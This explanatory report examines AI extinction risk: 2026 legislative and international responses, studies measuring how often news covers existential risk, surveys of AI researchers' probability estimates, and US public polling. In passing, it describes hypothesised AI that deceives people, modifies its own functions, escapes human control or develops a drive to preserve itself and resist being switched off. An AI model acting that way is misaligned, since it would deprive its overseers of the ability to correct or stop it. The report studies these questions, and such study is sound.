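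Coxon gave publicity and urgency to two efforts in Congress that were already under way. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that his resignation largely motivated a Senate bill by Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

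The Senate negotiators also had a somewhat different danger in mind than Coxon, who warned about superintelligent systems that nobody could control. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), Gold quotes Cruz as saying that the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". This is largely a problem of misuse, which fits more easily into existing law. By 14 September the negotiators were discussing whether to require AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. OpenAI also lobbied for national safety rules, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to choose "meaningful action over policy perfection".

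The momentum lasted about three weeks. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. A day later, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had almost no time left to act before the November elections. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that no committee would take up their bill before the elections, and Cruz said the two parties had not yet agreed on it, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

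Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing advanced systems. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Cappelletti considered the bill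 unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is unusually broad. News reports described the threshold as exceeding human cognition, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call a system that only matches human performance AGI, so the ban on superintelligence would also cover AGI. If Huang's claim that AGI has arrived is correct, the ban would cover systems already in use. A second test covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

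The day before the bill appeared, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall. On 29 September he and the heads or founders of leading companies, including Amodei, Huang and Musk, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies each promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later. Amodei said at the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

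On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. France had hosted the 2025 summit that played down safety. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month.

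Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also wanted shared computing power for poorer countries, which might otherwise have little say in how AI develops.

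Guterres repeated his appeal to the Security Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the dangers he described included AI that helps choose targets in war, AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate. He asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and common ways to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, and said the companies building them should be as accountable as makers of aircraft and medicines.

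## How much news coverage is about extinction

Warnings of human extinction reached large audiences between 2023 and 2026, but they made up a small part of what news outlets published about AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the articles that reported some harm from AI, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk. Yet Freethink's opinion piece *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the media of mid-2023 as "flooded with doomsday scenarios". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a percentage depends on which articles researchers collected and what they counted, and it does not show which stories people read.

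### How researchers count

The result of a content analysis depends on how researchers draw their sample, define their categories and sort the texts. They also check that different coders sort the same texts in the same way.

Researchers usually sample news coverage by keyword, which catches many articles that are not about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) searched 12 English-language outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles. Fewer than one in five were about AI. The others mentioned it in passing or matched by accident, as stories about Air India did.

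Allaham and colleagues searched for 41 terms, including "driverless car" and "virtual reality" but not "superintelligence". The search probably missed few articles about superintelligence, since most would also contain the words "artificial intelligence". The broad terms matter more, because they bring in articles that would rarely mention extinction. The search returned 1.2 million articles. The researchers kept those from national news outlets with a known political leaning, then lost about three-quarters of these to paywalls and missing pages. That left 42,853 articles, 43% of them American.

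They defined existential risks as those "concerning the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of human civilization". In practice they also included loss of control over AI and systems that act against human interests, so extinction alone would make up a smaller share.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort the articles. It wrote a one-sentence summary of each harm mentioned in an article, producing 47,731 statements from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these statements by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the whole set.

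Checking agreement takes some care when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each label 4% of statements "existential" at random. They will still agree on about 92% of the statements, nearly always that a statement is not existential. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The two human coders had an agreement score of 0.97 across all the categories, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

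GPT-4o did much worse overall but was fairly good at identifying existential risks. It found 95% of the statements that the human coders had put in that category, and 75% of the statements it labelled as existential risks were correct. The human coders found 38 such statements in their sample, so the model must have labelled about 48. If it overcounted to the same degree everywhere, the true share of articles would be closer to 6% than 7%.

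The published instructions to GPT-4o define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, which is the definition of a different category, ethical risks. If the model received those instructions, it must have relied on the category's name rather than the definition, since it could hardly have matched the human coders so well otherwise.

### A small share in most counts

In the 27-country study, about half of the articles that reported harm (50.6%) covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception. About a third (32.9%) covered legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination. Smaller shares covered cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI (14.2%), content-safety risks (8.29%), existential risks (7.24%) and environmental risks (1.86%). One article could count towards several categories.

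Existential risks ranked fifth of the six categories for which Allaham and colleagues reported article shares. These were the six, out of an original twelve, that GPT-4o recognised most reliably. Among all twelve, existential risks ranked ninth by number of statements, behind categories such as system failures, false information and problems of governance. Those shares also exclude the more than 26,000 of the 42,853 sampled articles that reported no harm from AI. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, less than 3% of the whole sample.

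The share varied modestly between regions. It was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and was 6.7% in North America. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The much higher figure for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, 23.1%, probably comes from only a few articles, since three out of 13 would give that share.

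*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, studied six countries separately, using a list of seven risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The list has no separate category for existential risk. It puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. This category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that reported harm, which is not the same as the share about extinction.

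The six-country study's more useful finding is that, within the category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on AI that might annihilate humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about failings such as ChatGPT's lack of a real moral compass. This fits the political difference in the 27-country study but only weakly confirms it, because both samples came from the same news database and months.

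Outside the English-speaking press, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of the 318 articles found in the search, 74 were actually about AI. The study counted a risk only if it was part of an article's core argument. Of the 74 articles, 31 concerned short-term risks, 32 concerned no risk and 11, or 15%, concerned long-term risks. Long-term risks included hypothetical dangers other than threats to humanity, so 15% is an upper limit for the share about existential risk.

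Very few people wrote those 11 articles. Academics wrote eight, and academics wrote two more with industry authors. One mathematician was responsible for four of the 11. No politician, campaigning organisation or computer scientist in the sample argued mainly about long-term risk. Outsiders write most opinion articles, and they write them to persuade, so the Swedish figures are better evidence of who pressed the argument than of how reporters covered AI.

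### More talk of unspecified danger

Coverage became more alarming after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, all free to read. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

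They then used software to label the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI with "semantic frames". In linguistics, a semantic frame is a type of situation with its usual participants, a narrower concept than Entman's framing. For example, a sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images has a warning frame, with the artists as the speaker. Warning frames became three times as common relative to other frames. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

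Software can detect a warning without identifying its subject, so two people each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of this change to particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

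These are shares of a much larger number of articles, so the figures imply that unspecified warnings about AI became more than ten times as numerous within a year. The researchers found articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so the real growth may have been smaller, though anyone who followed the news would still have noticed it.

Anthis and colleagues found similarly vague language by a different method. Their software grouped words that appear in similar contexts, using 371,312 newspaper articles published between January 2018 and June 2024 and 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter users. The researchers labelled the groups afterwards instead of fixing categories in advance. On Twitter, the group they labelled "existential risk" centred on words such as "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". One newspaper group, labelled simply "risks", centred on "risks", "pitfalls" and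 "potential", with no indication of what might go wrong. Another combined "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons". The researchers published only a selection of the groups, which illustrate how newspapers write about danger but not how much of the news is about extinction.

The four narratives that Anthis and colleagues cite do not measure that share either. They come from an October 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors. *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (University of Stuttgart, 2024) summarises the existential-risk narrative as the view that future systems could escape human control, perhaps with catastrophic results. According to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, Gilardi and his co-authors called for empirical research on these narratives and warned that dominant ones could skew policy. The four narratives are best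 treated as proposed categories for others to count. Allaham and colleagues cite the article among research that gives little evidence that news media have "succumbed to the rhetoric of a doomsday scenario".

### Why the figures range from 3% to 30%

The percentages differ mainly because the researchers counted different things and divided them by different totals.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
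|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles that mention an existential risk | All AI articles in the sample | Under 3% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles that mention an existential risk | Articles that report harm from AI | 7.24% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, Sweden | Opinion articles that argue about long-term risk | Opinion articles about AI | 15% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Articles on AI safety, failures and limitations | American articles that report harm from AI | 20.0% |
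| Ryazanov and colleagues, after ChatGPT | Sentences about broad or unspecified threats | Sentences related to danger | 28% or 30.5% |

Only the first two rows come close to measuring how much AI news mentions extinction. By those figures, extinction did not dominate AI news between 2022 and 2024, if "dominate" means taking up most of the coverage. Even a large error by GPT-4o would not change that, because the share for existential risks would have to be more than four times higher to overtake either of the two largest categories, societal risks and legal and rights-related risks.

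All these studies sampled writing about AI in general, including facial recognition and deepfakes, so a critic could accept every number in the table and still say that extinction dominates descriptions of AGI. Testing that claim would require a sample of articles about AGI or superintelligence, with separate counts for headlines and opening paragraphs.

### How extinction can still seem to dominate

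A small share of articles can attract a large share of the audience. Freethink gives examples from 2023. *Time* magazine put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover that June. A writer for *The Guardian* reported that his article on the worst outcomes of AI drew five times as many readers as his article on the best ones. The investor Ian Hogarth said that his essay on "God-like AI", which warned that the human race might become obsolete or be destroyed, was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website that day. These are selected cases, and the readership figures come from the writers themselves. If articles about existential risk made up 3% of AI news and each drew five times as many readers as the others, they would account for about 13% of AI news readership.

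People who read enough news also encounter rare stories. If 3% of AI articles mention an existential risk, someone who reads one randomly chosen AI article a day has a 60% chance of seeing at least one that does within a month. Such an article may be easier to remember than the others.

Timing may add to the impression. The 27-country figure is an average over 34 months, so it may obscure weeks of heavy extinction coverage. The sample of Ryazanov and colleagues ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. It includes the open letter calling for a pause and Hinton's departure from Google but stops just before the *Time* cover.

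If a reporter writes that experts fear the risks of AI, a careful coder will not record an existential risk, because the sentence does not mention one. A reader may still think of extinction after seeing the *Time* cover, or of losing a job if they work in a call centre. The growth in such vague warnings could therefore make coverage feel more apocalyptic without much change in the number of articles that mention extinction.

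North American readers also get gloomier news in general. Piper and Pearman used language models to extract the moral of each news story and judge its tone, and found more cautionary morals about AI in North America than in China, India or the Middle East. By their estimate, a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Articles about other subjects in the same North American outlets were even more likely to be negative, at 41%. When they allowed for the difference in tone, the regional gap in cautionary morals fell from 15 percentage points to 5. The words most typical of the North American morals included "greed", "exploitation" and "bias", which suggest anger at companies more than fear of extinction.

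### Gaps in the evidence

English-language news is heavily overrepresented in these studies. In India or Kenya, English-language coverage may differ considerably from what most people read or hear in other languages. The 27-country sample includes no Latin American country. Because of paywalls, Ryazanov and colleagues also had to leave out *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which may influence politicians and other journalists more than many free sites do.

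Three of the studies also used the same model for coding. Both studies by Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Piper and Pearman used it alongside Google's Gemini. If GPT-4o tends to misclassify a certain kind of warning, all three may contain the same error. Another model might give different results. When Piper and Pearman compared the two models' rankings of the most common moral keywords, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.40, on a scale where 1 means identical. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried Google's Gemma model on the Swedish articles, found its classification of risks unreliable and used human coders instead.

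None of these samples extends to September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Congress debated catastrophic risk. Piper and Pearman published their study a month later, but the articles they studied end in September 2024. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) covers *The Wall Street Journal* up to December 2025, but it measures AI risks in general, including those that matter to investors. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) has some data for 2026, but it comes from companies' annual reports. The share of those reports that mentioned any AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but this figure is not specific to extinction.

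The number of articles about extinction very probably rose in September 2026, given how many politicians responded to Coxon. It is harder to guess whether their share of AI news rose, because the press also gave heavy coverage to new models, mathematical results, data centres and falling share prices in the same weeks. Piper and Pearman suspect that events change the lessons journalists draw about AI less than one might expect, because each region's press habitually tells either good or bad news.

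## What surveys of AI researchers show

News stories about human extinction often cite a survey of AI researchers, and most of the figures they quote come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The typical respondent to the group's surveys put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or 10%. But when a team at University College London asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give a catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry more about another harm, such as fraud.

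### The AI Impacts surveys

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

The next survey, in October 2023, was much larger. The group wrote to authors from five conferences and a journal and offered them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, 15% of the 18,459 whose email addresses worked.

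Both surveys included two kinds of question about extinction. For the broader question, participants had to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

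Participants also received one of several direct questions, chosen at random. The basic question was how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and permanent way. Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts created a third version by adding "within the next 100 years" to the basic question.

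| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The often-quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from the last column. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in October 2025, think the similar answers suggest that the result does not depend on a particular wording.

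The medians are close, but two differences suggest that wording mattered. The mean was 9% when extinction was an example of one outcome among five, and 16.2% when people were asked about it directly. People also gave higher answers to the question about losing control than to the basic question, although any catastrophe from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe from AI advances. AI Impacts suggested that the same gap in 2022 could be due to chance, or to people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. The gap appeared again in 2023 among six times as many people, so chance is now the weaker explanation.

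### One set of answers, three headlines

Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities of extinction: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is almost 17%. Five of the eleven, or 45%, give at least 10%.

A newspaper could truthfully report that the median is 5%, that the mean is far higher, that nearly half say at least 10%, or that ten of the eleven think extinction is unlikely. If the most worried researcher answered 20% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to about 10%, but the median and the share answering at least 10% would stay the same. Because many people answer in round numbers, the difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" also matters. Only three of the eleven gave more than 10%. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" about shares that include people who answered exactly 10%.

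Researchers' answers varied widely. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* shows that the share who put it at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

### How the 2022 result became "half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. That month they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *The New York Times* that a survey had asked more than 700 researchers about the risk and that half had given this answer. AI Impacts lists ten publications that cited its 2022 survey, including this article and pieces in *The Economist*, *Vox* and *Politico*.

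The figure of one half matches the question about losing control, for which the median answer was 10%. Only 162 people answered that question, fewer than 4% of those AI Impacts contacted. The basic question had 149 responses and a median of 5%. The figure of 700 includes everyone who took any part of the survey.

The claim rested on 162 answers, enough to keep the sampling error to about eight percentage points either way. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the software assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered each one were a fair sample of all respondents. In 2022, 559 people answered the broader question, and 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

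More importantly, the talk omitted that the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and that the "AI researchers" were authors from two conferences who had chosen to reply. The claim also soon went out of date, because the share on the broader question fell from 48% to 38% in 2023.

Later publications have overstated the 2023 figures in similar ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the mean of 14.4% an "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment.

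*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, citing another source. Soon after, it correctly reports that 38% of survey respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That figure does little to support the claim of consensus, since the other 62% gave a lower chance.

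### What researchers have said since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" after the 2023 paper had appeared in a journal. More recent surveys by other groups mostly ask different questions, so they cannot show whether the 5% median has changed.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, mostly from academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

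In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can reasonably hold both views if they think that a danger deserves study and that the press exaggerates it.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He concludes that explaining the concepts better would help, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in the field, and they may account for part of the pattern.

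The UCL team surveyed far more people, analysing 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team had first published results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
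| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

No single worry dominated the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", since more people wrote about controlling advanced AI. Adding the answers about alignment, disempowerment and advanced AI to those about existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use alone.

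O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides the diversity of researchers' concerns. This criticism is reasonable, but their own question doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, because each person had to choose one main worry. AI Impacts' respondents also put other dangers first when given a list. In 2023, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and AI with wrongly set goals was not among the five most concerning scenarios.

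The 2025 panel report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included a survey of 475 people. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk, and both predate the models of 2026.

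Two papers from 2026 reuse the basic AI Impacts question, but neither is a new survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% from people at a Harvard University event before it began. They had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the question's wording slightly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a median answer of 10% from 241 AI models. The models' answers varied far less than researchers' answers do, but the models were trained on human writing that includes discussion of these surveys, so the similarity of their answers is poor evidence about the risk itself.

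### Personal estimates, or P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, with Bengio at 20% and Hendrycks above 80%. Such a list covers well-known people who chose to give a number, so its average is not meaningful.

The people on these lists were often answering different questions. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a disaster that people recover from.

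Estimates also differ in their time horizons and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several from around the time of Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepted Williams's figure, but thought there was an even chance of regulation and that it would remove the danger, would put the overall risk at 35%.

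### Experts and trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the results:

| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
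| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. All these figures are below the AI Impacts medians, but the institute asked only about extinction by a set date, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

Neither group is clearly more trustworthy. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. AI experts know the technology better, but people who already took a danger seriously may be more likely to specialise in it.

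Some of AI researchers' forecasts about the pace of progress have been poor. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. The error shows that expertise in AI does not guarantee good forecasts about it, but not that the researchers' estimates of extinction risk were too low, because a technology can arrive early and still be safe.

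The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and forecasters who make repeated predictions about AI. Their shorter-term predictions can build up a track record, though even an accurate one would be only indirect evidence about extinction.

### Who replies, and how the question is put

Most people who receive these surveys do not answer them. In 2023, 58% of those who answered the broader AI Impacts question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the share among people who did not reply were only ten points lower, at 48%, those giving it at least that chance would not be a majority of everyone contacted.

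AI Impacts has some evidence that concerned researchers did not inflate its results. The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Committed campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the median, though a smaller bias remains possible.

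The UCL survey is more vulnerable to the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited.

Critics also object to the choice of experts and questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen.

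Some of these critics point out that Open Philanthropy partly funded the survey. Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Dietterich's complaint about the questions applies more strongly to the broader question, which told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, than to the direct ones, which did not.

Experts' forecasts can change greatly with a question's wording. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean a chance that small, since they could easily have written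 0% or 1%. This is a good reason to read 5% as a sign of real concern, though not as a measurement of the risk.

AI Impacts also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

### Likely, possible or a priority

People use these surveys to support three different claims.

No survey of AI researchers described here shows that most of them consider extinction likely. The median answer to every AI Impacts question was 10% or less, so at least half of respondents gave no more than a one-in-ten chance, even when the question included disempowerment. On the broader question in 2023, only about one respondent in ten gave 25% or more.

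Most AI researchers who replied to the AI Impacts surveys gave at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The surveys do not establish that most would give at least 10%. More than half did so on only one question, about losing control of AI, and that share, 51%, is within sampling error of an even split. A 2019 survey found a median estimate of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

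In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, but no survey covered here shows that most researchers want this for extinction risk specifically. AI Impacts defined safety research to include making AI systems easier to interpret and, for half of the respondents, reducing bias. In 2022, after AI Impacts described the alignment problem to respondents, 58% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

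## What the public believes, and whether talk of extinction displaces other worries

The public's answers to questions about extinction depend even more on the wording than AI researchers' answers do. In December 2025, 24% of one American sample named AI in reply to an open question about possible causes of human extinction, which did not mention AI. Two months earlier, 53% of another sample, asked specifically about AI, said it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Critics of the extinction framing mostly worry that fear of extinction may make people less concerned about the harm AI already does. Two political scientists have tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people.

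### Questions that do not mention AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022. It asks them to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". A list that includes AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as awareness of the risk, but one that mentions only "technology" does not. The share who named AI was 7% in the first survey, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% after the summer of 2026, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

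The Observatory uses samples of 300 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. With a sample that small, chance could move a figure of 34% by about five points either way. The rise from 12% to 15% may therefore be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% is too large to dismiss as sampling error. Otto, who posted the results for the Observatory, calls the method rough, admits that some participants contradict themselves, and trusts the upward trend more than any single figure. Even the trend could be misleading if Prolific's participants hear more about AI than other Americans do and that difference has grown.

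People can also name AI without fearing it, because respondents have to list three events even if they think extinction is almost impossible. The question also measures whether people who are asked about extinction think of AI, whereas the complaint about framing is about whether people who hear about AI think of extinction. A parent might list AI as a cause of extinction and still think mainly of homework when AI comes up.

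Results differ again when people choose from a list of answers. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov showed 1,128 American citizens eleven possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 16% chose robots or AI, which came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and barely ahead of a volcano or tsunami. The list should have reminded people of AI, but also of the other causes.

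### Questions that mention AI

YouGov has also repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could wipe out humanity. In April 2023, 46% of more than 20,000 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in a smaller poll that November, with 18% very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). It had fallen to 37% by March 2025, little changed from the previous December, but was back at 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

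| Date | Named AI as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 46% |
| November 2023 | – | 43% |
| April 2024 | 15% | – |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | – | 43% |
| December 2025 | 24% | – |
| After summer 2026 | 34% | – |

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of people who thought of AI unprompted doubled, while the share who expressed concern when YouGov raised the subject hardly changed. These trends are compatible because a prompted question suggests the idea even to people who would never have brought it up. More news about AI could make extinction come to mind sooner for people who already found it plausible, without persuading many others.

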